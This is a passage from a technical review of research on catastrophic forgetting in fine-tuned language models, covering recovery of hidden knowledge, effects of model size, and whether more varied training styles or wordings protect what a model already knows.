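These results reveal a confounder in the imitation experiments, because ChatGPT's long answers must have contained many facts that LLaMA 7B did not know. But new facts probably explain only part of the imitation models' loss of knowledge. The harm in the question-and-answer studies came mostly after repeated passes over the training data, and the imitation models were normally trained for only one pass.

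### A sudden collapse and a slow erosion

Some studies find a much faster loss. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. The models' recall of facts about the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when they had learned very little about the new people.

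Zucchet and colleagues considered two explanations. New names might disturb the attention patterns that the model uses to look up a person, leaving the stored facts intact, but those patterns hardly changed, which mostly rules this out. Training on the new people might instead corrupt the associations stored in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The researchers favour this explanation because a tiny network with no attention showed the same collapse. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such loss, even though the data was narrower.

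*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar collapse but showed that the model still stored the facts. The researchers first trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and on questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in 150 steps.

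At various points, Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on half of the original questions for one pass and tested it on the other half. The facts were independent of one another, so a model that had lost the second half could not have worked them out from the first. Retraining brought accuracy back to nearly 100% after 150 steps on the new people, and to 96% at the end of training. They call this "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of task alignment, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

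Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, combine the two findings. Zucchet is one of the authors. In their experiments, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model trained only on new facts, and then slowly declined. They explain this with a simple memory whose keys all share a common component of strength $\alpha$. At first, the internal state $h$ for every old fact moves in the same direction:

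$$\dot{h}_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

where $\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$ is the average gradient from the new facts. Suppose an old question has the answer Boston, with a score of 5, and other cities in the old data score at most 3. If all the new answers come from a different set of cities, training might add 4 points to every city in that set. One that used to score 3 now scores 7 and beats Boston. But Boston still beats the other old cities, so the model has kept the information that distinguishes one old fact from another.

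The shift reverses once the model has learned the new facts individually, because it then makes them harder to tell apart. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. When the new answers came from the same range as the old ones, the shared shift mostly cancelled out and only the slow decline remained.

Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model. They removed the strongest direction of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Without this edit, the model recovered the old facts only if the new ones were arbitrary, such as an invented person's employer. If the new facts followed a pattern, as when a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, the change in that direction kept helping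 the model and the old facts stayed hard to reach.

This is the most plausible mechanism so far by which uniform data could hide knowledge, because a shared style also pushes the model in the same direction on every example. If the style keeps helping the model predict its training text, the shift might also persist. But Palit and colleagues varied the answers, not the style, and their mechanism requires a push towards wrong answers. A push towards ChatGPT's essay format doesn't obviously favour Sydney over Canberra. It could easily make the model begin an essay when the test requires one word.

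### Mistaking the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt, and leaves its ability to do the old task intact. The idea is easy to express with probabilities. If $\theta$ stands for a task the model might be doing, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid x)$$

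Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it treats a prompt as a trivia question, and never when it treats it as something else. If fine-tuning lowers the probability that it treats the prompt as trivia from 95% to 10%, the chance of a correct answer falls from about 86% to 9%, with no loss of knowledge. The True/False answers that mT5 gave to trivia questions are consistent with this explanation. If $\theta$ stands for a style, a shift in the prior over $\theta$ could have the same effect.

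Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, say that the original evidence for this hypothesis came from synthetic data and small transformers. They tested the hypothesis on models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters that had learned a series of language tasks. In one test, they gave the models the opening of a correct explanation. Llama 2 13B needed 30% to 40% of the explanation to regain its old accuracy, and the smallest model needed 80%. The researchers acknowledge that openings this long can give away the answer.

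They then searched for meaningless strings of characters that would make the model answer correctly when added to the prompt. This recovered correct answers to over 90% of the sampled questions that each model had answered correctly and then "forgotten". But they optimised a separate string for each question to produce the right answer or the start of a correct explanation, and the tasks had only a few possible answers. Running the same search on questions the model had never been able to answer would show how much of this success came from the search itself.

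Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited the model's internal states instead. A function vector summarizes the activity that a task produces in the model's most relevant attention heads. After fine-tuning on other tasks, adding the old task's original vector raised scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, by an average of 7.3 points. In one case, subtracting the new task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. For the additions, the researchers reported the best result from five layers, which somewhat overstates the method's benefit. They conclude that new functions overshadow old ones without overwriting them, but HellaSwag tests common sense rather than recall of particular facts.

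The test closest to a pure change of style involves TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) reports that the chat version predicted ordinary text slightly worse than the pretrained version. Adding a trained soft prompt to the chat version removed nearly all the difference. Some of that improvement may have come from what the prompt itself learned, since a soft prompt also slightly improved the pretrained version.

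### Recovery through reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) found that this can restore abilities that models lose in supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The scores below are averages over six other tests, including science questions, instruction-following and truthfulness.

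| Model | Best point in fine-tuning | End of fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.36 | 41.98 | 43.57 | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. The 7B model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 66.96 to 59.50 and then returned to 65.20. Its instruction-following score fell from 61.37 to 52.13 and barely recovered. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ended above its earlier peak, but the test probably used only 70 questions, because all the reported scores are multiples of one seventieth. If so, the model got one fewer question right and then four more.

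The model is unlikely to have learned the facts behind TruthfulQA from mathematics problems, so it probably hadn't lost them. The other gains are harder to interpret because reinforcement learning can also improve the reasoning that some of these tests require.

Jin and colleagues also studied a card game in which the model combined four numbers to reach a target. Format errors stopped falling by checkpoint 50, while accuracy under changed rules peaked around checkpoint 140 and then declined, so formatting did not cause the decline. Reinforcement learning reversed part of the decline only when started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Outside that range, the model succeeded too rarely or too often for the rewards to provide a useful signal.

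### How much of the loss is recoverable

Researchers who tested properly for recovery have usually recovered most of the loss. Retraining restored about 95% of it in Zheng and colleagues' biographies and 98% in Sheikh's mathematics experiment. Student models trained on another model's chat answers also regained most of their mathematical ability after brief training on their own earlier answers. When a loss is due only to a change in style or format, probably well over half of it is therefore recoverable, and it may be close to all. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies measured recall of real facts after fine-tuning that changed only the style.

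Broader surveys of forgetting also suggest that knowledge from pretraining is fairly durable. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that training models on new information often lowered their instruction-following scores by 8 to 15 points but hardly changed their scores on MMLU and similar tests. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted questions that models answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning of base models.

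The slow erosion is the most likely to cause permanent loss, but it has had the fewest recovery tests. Kaplan and colleagues accept that their models may still store some of the facts they stopped recalling. Nobody has tried to recover the 40 points that PaLM 2-S lost after 50 passes over unknown facts.

The imitation models need the same tests. Besides marking LLaMA 7B's answers for correctness in any wording, someone could give the fine-tuned model several examples of short answers in the prompt. If the score stayed low, they could train the model for a few dozen updates on short answers to unrelated questions that the original model already got right. The original LLaMA would need the same examples and extra training for comparison, because short question-answer pairs raised its score even without earlier damage.

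## Whether small models suffer more

The fourth claim is that small models suffer more than large ones. Most of the experiments so far used only one or two model sizes, so they hardly test it. There are good theoretical reasons to believe it, but researchers who compared several sizes got contradictory results, partly because they measured forgetting in different ways.

### Why size might matter

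Small models can store less than large ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 250 to 500 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. Because small models are cheap to run, developers also train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 7 to 20 that make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Once a model has used up its capacity, it can learn more only by overwriting some of what it has stored.

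The representations of different facts may also overlap more in a small model. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the similarity of their internal representations. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that the representations of different classes overlapped less in larger pretrained image classifiers.

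A small model may also assign a lower prior probability to the teacher's style. If that probability is 0.1% rather than 1%, learning the style reduces the model's loss by 6.9 nats per document instead of 4.6. Ghosh and colleagues saw smaller token shifts in larger models, which is consistent with this.

On the other hand, a style takes very little capacity to store. One estimate puts a tone at about 5 bits, and a LoRA with a few hundredths of a percent as many parameters as LLaMA 2 was enough to shift that model's style. Learning a style therefore can't use up the capacity of even a very small language model, although learning the facts and skills in the same data might. A large model also knows more facts, so it can forget more of them than a small model does and still keep a larger share.

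### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic measurements of forgetting in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. In 1,500 runs, they then fine-tuned all the weights on 12 kinds of text, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens and mixing in up to 5% of pretraining text. They measured forgetting at the point in each run where the model best predicted unseen text of the kind it was being fine-tuned on.

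The loss on general web text after fine-tuning closely followed the formula

$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of distinct new tokens and $p$ is the share of pretraining text in the mix. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. The average error was about 0.5% of the loss.

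For scientific papers, $\alpha$ is 0.74, $\beta$ is 0.30, $A$ is 1,523, $B$ is 544 and $E$ is 0.06. With 3 million new tokens, the loss on web text then rises by the following amounts, in nats per token.

| Pretraining text in the mix | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The constant $E$ contributes 0.06 to every figure. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and would raise the loss a little even if the model were still training on pretraining text. Without $E$ or any pretraining text in the mix, the loss rises by 0.31 for the smallest model and 0.025 for the largest, which is 31 times the size and forgets about a thirteenth as much. Ten times as much new text would double both figures.

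Mixing 1% pretraining text into the fine-tuning data prevents most of the forgetting, and small models benefit the most. The smallest model then forgets only as much as a model 6.4 times its size would without the added text. In one typical run, that 1% came to about 600,000 tokens, and it hardly affected how well the model learned the new text.

These results support the fourth claim, with two reservations. First, each model was pretrained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were also trained on far more text. Second, a higher loss on web text includes any change in the model's predictions about topic and style. In Zhang and Wu's experiments, those predictions shifted substantially while the MMLU score barely changed, so the formula doesn't measure how many facts a model forgets.

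### Whether capacity is the reason

Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models have to divide their capacity between old and new text. *Forgetting in Language Models* tests this idea more directly. The researchers pretrained two versions of a 6-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens in total). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing each model's predictions on text it had generated.

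The lightly trained version got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. In the heavily trained version, any improvement in Spanish made English worse, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two languages. Limited capacity therefore sets a lower bound on forgetting, although the researchers showed this by experiment and did not derive a formula for it.

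Among models pretrained to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models could not reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

Most of these models had 46 million parameters or fewer, so it's unclear how close the models people use are to the bound. In the paper's only experiment with a billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. The same kind of penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on science and general knowledge. The model evidently had room for a new programming language, which needs much more capacity than a new style.

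Forgetting can also begin well before a model reaches the limit of its capacity. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares pretraining methods in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. A method that steers training towards weights where small changes do little harm reduced the forgetting from fine-tuning on code by 80%, at the same fine-tuning loss. A difference in parameter count can't explain that reduction. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) mentions limited capacity as one possible reason longer pretraining makes models forget more, but looks for the cause in the optimisation.

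In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found forgetting that did not help models learn. They trained models on Korean text while freezing different groups of weights, including some in the output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. In five models with roughly 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% without slowing the learning of Korean. If the models had needed those weights to store Korean, freezing them should have slowed learning. With English instruction data, which uses familiar vocabulary, the output embeddings accounted for much less of the forgetting.

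### Why the comparisons disagree

Researchers often cite Ramasesh and colleagues as evidence that larger models forget less. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, which learned to recognise five kinds of object and then five others. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. They ran only one test on language, training models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The larger models reached better combined accuracy on the two.

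These tests measure how well a model retains a task it learned during fine-tuning, not what it learned in pretraining. The paper reports much heavier losses on the pretraining task. After fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, one image network's accuracy on the pretraining task fell from 37.9% to 0.01%, and the accuracy of a network more than four times as large fell from 44.6% to 0.3%. The larger network lost more points only because it started with higher accuracy.

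The same problem affects the best-known opposing result, that forgetting gets worse with model size. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached this conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* after fine-tuning BLOOMZ models on five writing tasks in succession, including text simplification and headline writing. Guessing scores 25% on both of the tests below. The last column shows how much of each model's lead over guessing on the reading test remained after fine-tuning.

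| Parameters | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reading before | Reading after | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 36.8% | 27.3% | 19% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 42.7% | 30.1% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 31.4% | 27% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 48.8% | 33.1% | 34% |

On MMLU, all four models ended close to guessing, so the largest fell furthest because it started highest, as Luo and colleagues also suggest. The reading test allows a better comparison, and there the largest model kept the greatest share of its lead over guessing. By this measure, their data suggest that larger models forget less.

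Earlier training mattered at least as much as size. In the same study, LLaMA 7B fell from 37% to 24% on MMLU. Alpaca 7B, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 synthetic instructions from one teacher model, fell only from 39% to 30%. That earlier fine-tuning seems to have protected the model in this case.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) provide newer, stronger evidence in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of each of five similar tasks. The scores are averages over six general tests.

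| Parameters | Before | After | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 38.8 | 19% |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 44.0 | 25% |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 49.1 | 26% |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 47.4 | 31% |

The largest model ended with a lower score than the 7-billion-parameter one, so a higher starting score can't be the whole explanation. The training settings may also have contributed. The researchers chose the learning rate in trials on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size. The largest model's LoRA also had about 39 million trainable parameters, compared with 7 million for the smallest. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that forgetting in Llama 2 7B Chat increased with both the number of trained parameters and the number of training steps.

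The six tests also include programming and instruction-following, and a model that has just learned to write headlines could fail these without having lost any knowledge. When Riemer and colleagues added a moderate penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, no model lost more than 2 points.

The amount of training also affects the comparison. Han and colleagues trained Pythia models on the same 40 million tokens of Korean. Loss on the kinds of text the models were trained on earlier rose by 1.45 nats in the model with 160 million parameters and by 0.10 in the one with 12 billion. But the larger model was trained on about 70 times fewer new tokens per parameter. In a longer run, its forgetting rose from 0.044 nats at 40 million tokens to 0.076 at 160 million.

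Even then, it had forgotten far less than the 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose loss rose by 0.47 nats after about twice as many tokens per parameter. But each model had its own learning rate, which may explain some of the difference. The model family also mattered, as OLMo-2-1B's loss rose by 1.14 nats, more than twice as much as that of the similarly sized Pythia model.

Results from smaller networks also depend on how long the networks are trained. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found a surprisingly large benefit from width, but *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that longer training can cancel the benefit of scale.

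A fairer comparison would measure how much each model forgets for the same gain on the new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) makes this comparison for science questions, and models of every size tested reached high accuracy only by losing a substantial part of their earlier performance.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 7B lost much less of its ability to translate languages outside the training data than the 0.5B version did. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent effect of size across seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, fine-tuned on legal and medical data. Both results could be right if greater size helps mainly below a few billion parameters and differences between model families matter more above that.

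### Size and uniform style together

A direct test of the fourth claim would vary both model size and data uniformity. The comparisons above were not designed to do this, but some evidence comes close.

The imitation experiments measured factual recall in two sizes of LLaMA after training on the same uniform data, ChatGPT's conversations. The 7B model lost 41% of its score on Natural Questions and the 13B model lost 25%, which fits the claim that smaller models suffer more. But the experiments covered only two models, and the answer format may explain much of the drop.

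Li, Yue and colleagues found that small students have more trouble learning reasoning from strong teachers. However, this is a failure to learn rather than forgetting, and larger students can also forget, as Qwen3-32B did after training on another model's text.

What small models lose may also be harder to restore. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the two Qwen2.5 models lost about the same number of points in fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning restored much less of the loss in the smaller one. This suggests that a small model can end up worse off even if it forgets no more at first, although a larger model may simply gain more from reinforcement learning.

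Bethune and colleagues' constants allow a rough comparison of the effects of model size and text uniformity, because some of their 12 kinds of text are much more formulaic than others. The table shows the rise in loss on web text, excluding $E$, after fine-tuning on 3 million new tokens with no pretraining text mixed in.

| New text | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
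| Computer-generated mathematics exercises | 0.64 | 0.05 | 13 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 0.10 | 0.007 | 15 |
| Old books | 0.19 | 0.01 | 16 |
| Wikipedia | 0.10 | 0.02 | 6 |
| Emails | 0.27 | 0.06 | 5 |
| General web pages | 0.08 | 0.03 | 3 |

The small model's disadvantage is greatest with the exercises, abstracts and old books, and smallest with web pages. Familiarity fits this pattern better than uniformity does, since the models had learned from web pages and had probably seen much less text like old books. Uniformity could explain the results for the exercises and abstracts, which are very uniform, and the web pages, which are very varied, but not for the old books, which come from many authors and put the small model at just as great a disadvantage. Familiarity doesn't explain the result for the emails, however, and the smallest figures in the table are within the formula's average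 error.

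## Trials of more varied training data

The fifth claim is that if a uniform style harms a small model, training the model on several styles should help. Diversity can mean at least four things, and most trials of "diverse" data changed something other than style. The large amount of research that seems to support the claim is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

| Kind of variety | What differs between examples |
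|---|---|
| Style | Tone, layout, sentence patterns and length |
| Topic | The subject matter |
| Task | What the prompt asks for, such as a translation or an answer |
| Wording | The words that state one particular fact |

Training data can vary in topic, wording, task or style. A thousand encyclopaedia entries on different subjects vary in topic but hardly in style. "She was born in Princeton" and "She originated from Princeton" differ in wording, but both could come from the same dry biography. Rewording a fact also exposes the model to it again, which the other kinds of variety don't do. The mixture of entailment and translation that preserved most of mT5's trivia score varied the task.

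### A theoretical case for mixing styles

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* how learning a teacher's style could damage old knowledge even if every training answer is correct. They studied a small linear classifier, not a language model. It chooses between two answers, each with several tokens that differ only in style, as "4" and "four" do.

Suppose the classifier starts with no preference between styles. An average step of supervised fine-tuning then changes the style part of token $a$'s weights by

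$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu$$

leaving out the direction that determines the right answer. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M$ is the number of styles for each answer, $\rho(a)$ is how often the teacher uses this style for this answer, and $\mu$ is the average prompt in the task. With six styles, a teacher that always uses the same one gives it a push of $\frac{5}{12}\eta\mu$. A teacher that uses all six equally gives no push at all.

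The push does harm because it depends on the prompt. It raises the favoured token's score on any prompt that resembles the new task's average, including prompts from an old task where that token is wrong. In simulations of eight tasks learned in sequence, supervised fine-tuning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning when the teacher had no favourite style and each step averaged over 10,000 prompts. With only 25 prompts per task, supervised fine-tuning still made more errors.

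This supports the fifth claim less strongly than it first appears to. The proof of forgetting requires the teacher's preference to be stronger for one answer than for the other. A teacher that writes every answer in one style doesn't meet that condition, so the proof doesn't cover a perfectly uniform dataset. The forgetting in this model is also temporary, because further training with small enough steps and no sampling noise brings the errors on both tasks back to zero.

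### Several source models instead of one

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) varied the number of models that wrote the training answers. They took about 13,500 prompts from Dolly and used LoRA to fine-tune a student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three sets of answers. The student wrote the first set. Four models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, including the student, each wrote a random quarter of the second. The third was Dolly's original human answers.

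The perplexities in the table are for unseen human answers. Lexical diversity would be 100 if an answer never repeated a word or short phrase. Self-preference is how much the model favours its own summaries over other authors' when it judges pairs, and zero means no bias.

| Author of the training answers | Perplexity on human text | Lexical diversity | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.33 | 75.1 | 0.258 |
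| The student | 11.04 | 73.1 | 0.193 |
| Four models | 6.88 | 75.5 | 0.159 |
| People | 4.34 | 76.6 | −0.013 |

The four-model data gave better results than the student's own answers on all three measures. The student's answers were the most familiar text to it, but training on them still made it worse at predicting human text, which counts against the view that only unfamiliar text does harm.

The researchers' sampling settings may explain this. They used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. At that temperature, a model with two options at 80% and 20% probability picks the second only about 12% of the time. They also excluded the least likely words. The student therefore trained on a more predictable version of its own writing and probably became too confident in common words, which human authors often avoid. The other models' answers were less predictable to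 the student, so they would have caused less of this overconfidence, whatever their styles.

The same test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave a milder result. Fine-tuning on its own answers barely changed its perplexity on human text, from 5.94 to 5.86, while fine-tuning on answers from four models of similar size lowered it to 4.42. The comparison covers only two student models, so it is weak evidence that small models suffer more.

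When the 70B model trained on answers from medium-sized or large models, mixing sources rather than using one made it more likely to give harmful answers to prompts designed to get around its safety training.

The answers also differed in content and length. The student's averaged 248 tokens, and those from one of the other models averaged 165. Schaffelder and Gatt showed that mixed sources can keep a model's predictions broader, but they did not test whether mixed sources also help it remember facts.

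### Styles and topics in pretraining text

Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) separated style from topic more clearly in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, but they varied the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on real text plus various synthetic texts, then fine-tuned them all on the same instructions.

To measure diversity, they had a language model sort ten texts at a time into clusters and repeated this 5,000 times. The score is

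$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i}{S_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of clusters in round $i$ and $S_i$ is the number of texts per cluster. Five clusters of two texts give 2.5, while a single cluster of ten gives 0.1. Datasets with higher scores generally produced better models. But the language model chose its own criteria for sorting, which included both subject and narrative structure, so this correlation can't show whether topic or style mattered.

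A comparison of prompts for generating synthetic text is more informative. GPT-4o wrote about topics from a pool of 620,000, using a single textbook style in one version and four styles in another: narrative textbook, academic textbook, blog post and how-to guide. In a further version, it also chose a suitable reader for each text. The scores are average accuracies on eight tests, mostly of common sense and school science, after fine-tuning.

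| Synthetic text in pretraining | 350 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.00 | 57.16 |
| Textbook style | 53.03 | 59.88 |
| Four styles | 53.37 | 60.97 |
| Four styles and varied readers | 54.29 | 61.32 |

The extra styles added 0.34 points for the smaller model and 1.09 for the larger. Nearly half of the larger gain came from a four-point rise on COPA, where all the scores are whole percentages, consistent with a test of 100 questions. The other seven scores also rose, by an average of about 0.65 points. The four-style dataset was also about a fifth larger, so training repeated it less, and GPT-4o wrote new text for each style instead of rewriting the same content.

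Adding topics raised scores by a similar amount. With 20 texts per topic, going from 100,000 topics to 300,000 raised the fine-tuned scores from 51.83 to 53.04 for the smaller model and from 58.19 to 58.65 for the larger. With 30 texts per topic, the larger model gained nothing. The smaller model scored 53.02 with a mix of text from four source models, barely above the 52.85 it scored with GPT-4o's text alone.

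These benefits are modest and concern what models learn. Chen and colleagues did not vary the fine-tuning data or measure what fine-tuning made the models forget.

*NADS* (2026) measures general abilities after fine-tuning on selected examples. Removing the part of its selection method that favours diverse examples lowered the general abilities score from 42.52 to 40.21. However, selecting different examples also changes the content of the training data, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of style.

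### The same fact in several wordings

The largest benefits come from varying how the training text presents each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

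| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings in the same fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

In the first case, the model could recite its training text almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about it. A larger model and more passes through the biographies didn't solve the problem.

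To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li probed the model's internal state for each fact at different points in a biography. With a single fixed biography, the probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had stored the employer but could retrieve it only after the earlier sentences.

This is because those sentences identify the person as well as the name does. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so only one or two people on average shared each date, and their birth cities usually distinguished them. The model could therefore learn that someone born on a certain date in a certain city went to a certain university, without linking the university to the name. That doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name.

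Shuffling the sentences makes this shortcut unreliable. A biography might now begin with the employer, so the model would have only the name to predict it from. After the model was trained on five shuffled wordings, the probes could recover nearly every fact before any of them appeared in the biography.

Not every fact needs to appear in several varied versions. Accuracy for people with one shuffled biography each was 4.4%, but it rose to 86.8% when the pretraining data also included another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each. The model seems to have learned from the additional biographies to associate facts with names. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia did not have the same effect.

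All the biographies in these experiments were short, dry and built from similar templates. A small model can therefore learn facts very well from data in one style if the wording and order vary. The gains were in learning new facts, so they don't show that rewording protects facts the model already knew.

A few paraphrases of each fact may be enough during fine-tuning. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) found that a Llama model's accuracy on new facts about companies began to level off at around three paraphrases per fact.

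Paraphrasing may not help very small models at all. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text improved performance for about 20 exposures, and then performance collapsed. Paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and they slightly harmed a 1-billion-parameter model. Their benefit also depended on batch size. With batches of 256, unchanged text did nearly as well as paraphrases on questions that required inference, probably because large batches contain more general text, which also reduces overfitting. At that batch size, unchanged text was better than paraphrases for learning the facts themselves.

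### Rewording and old knowledge

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, ran the trial that comes closest to testing the fifth claim. They used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct new facts, training on each fact's original question either alone or with one or ten rewordings. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to reword the questions and kept the answers the same.

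They then tested the model on about 21,000 questions, sorted by whether it originally got them right always, sometimes or never. The table shows how often facts moved to a worse category.

| New facts | No rewordings | One per question | Ten per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.154 | 0.187 |
| 50 | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.174 |

Rewording reduced the losses when the model was trained on ten new facts, but slightly increased them when it was trained on one or 50. The ten-fact result looks unreliable because, without rewordings, training on ten new facts caused larger losses than training on 50.

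The amount of training also differed. Every run made ten passes through its data in batches of 16, so fifty questions took about 40 steps, while the same questions with ten rewordings each took about 350. The extra steps could have harmed the model enough to hide any benefit from the rewordings. A fairer comparison would use the same number of steps and replace repeated questions with reworded ones.

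Even then, the trial would test varied wording in the questions, not varied style in the answers. Pletenev and colleagues did find harm from a lack of variety in content. When the new facts were biased towards certain entities, the model tended to fall back on a few overrepresented answers. Rewriting the same answers in new styles would not fix that.

### Questions or articles

*From Style to Facts* compared Gemini 1.5 models trained on the same facts in different formats: question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play, Wikipedia-style articles and reasoning problems. The researchers allowed about 10,000 characters of training text per fact in every format, and tested only facts that the models could use reliably when the prompt contained them.

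Models usually did best when the test resembled the training data. The exception was filling in blanks in articles, where training on question-answer pairs worked better than training on articles. Training on articles gave fairly poor results on every kind of test. Training on question-answer pairs gave bad results only on reasoning problems, where training on reasoning problems worked best.

Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest a possible explanation: the many other facts in a long article can help the model predict each one, while a question gives it little besides the subject's name. *From Style to Facts* didn't test this, and found no simple explanation in the amount of information each format carried.

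Numbers were also harder for the models to learn than categories, especially from articles. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the exact number, answering 912 donors, for instance, when the correct figure was 578. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion.

Each training set used a single format, so these experiments compare one uniform dataset with another. They show that format matters a great deal for learning new facts, but not whether a mixture of formats would do better than question-answer pairs alone, or which format best protects what a model already knows.

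### How to test a mixture of styles

No published experiment seems to have varied only the number of styles in the training data, keeping the content fixed, and then measured how much knowledge the model retained. The fifth claim is therefore untested in its exact form, though the experiment would not be especially difficult.

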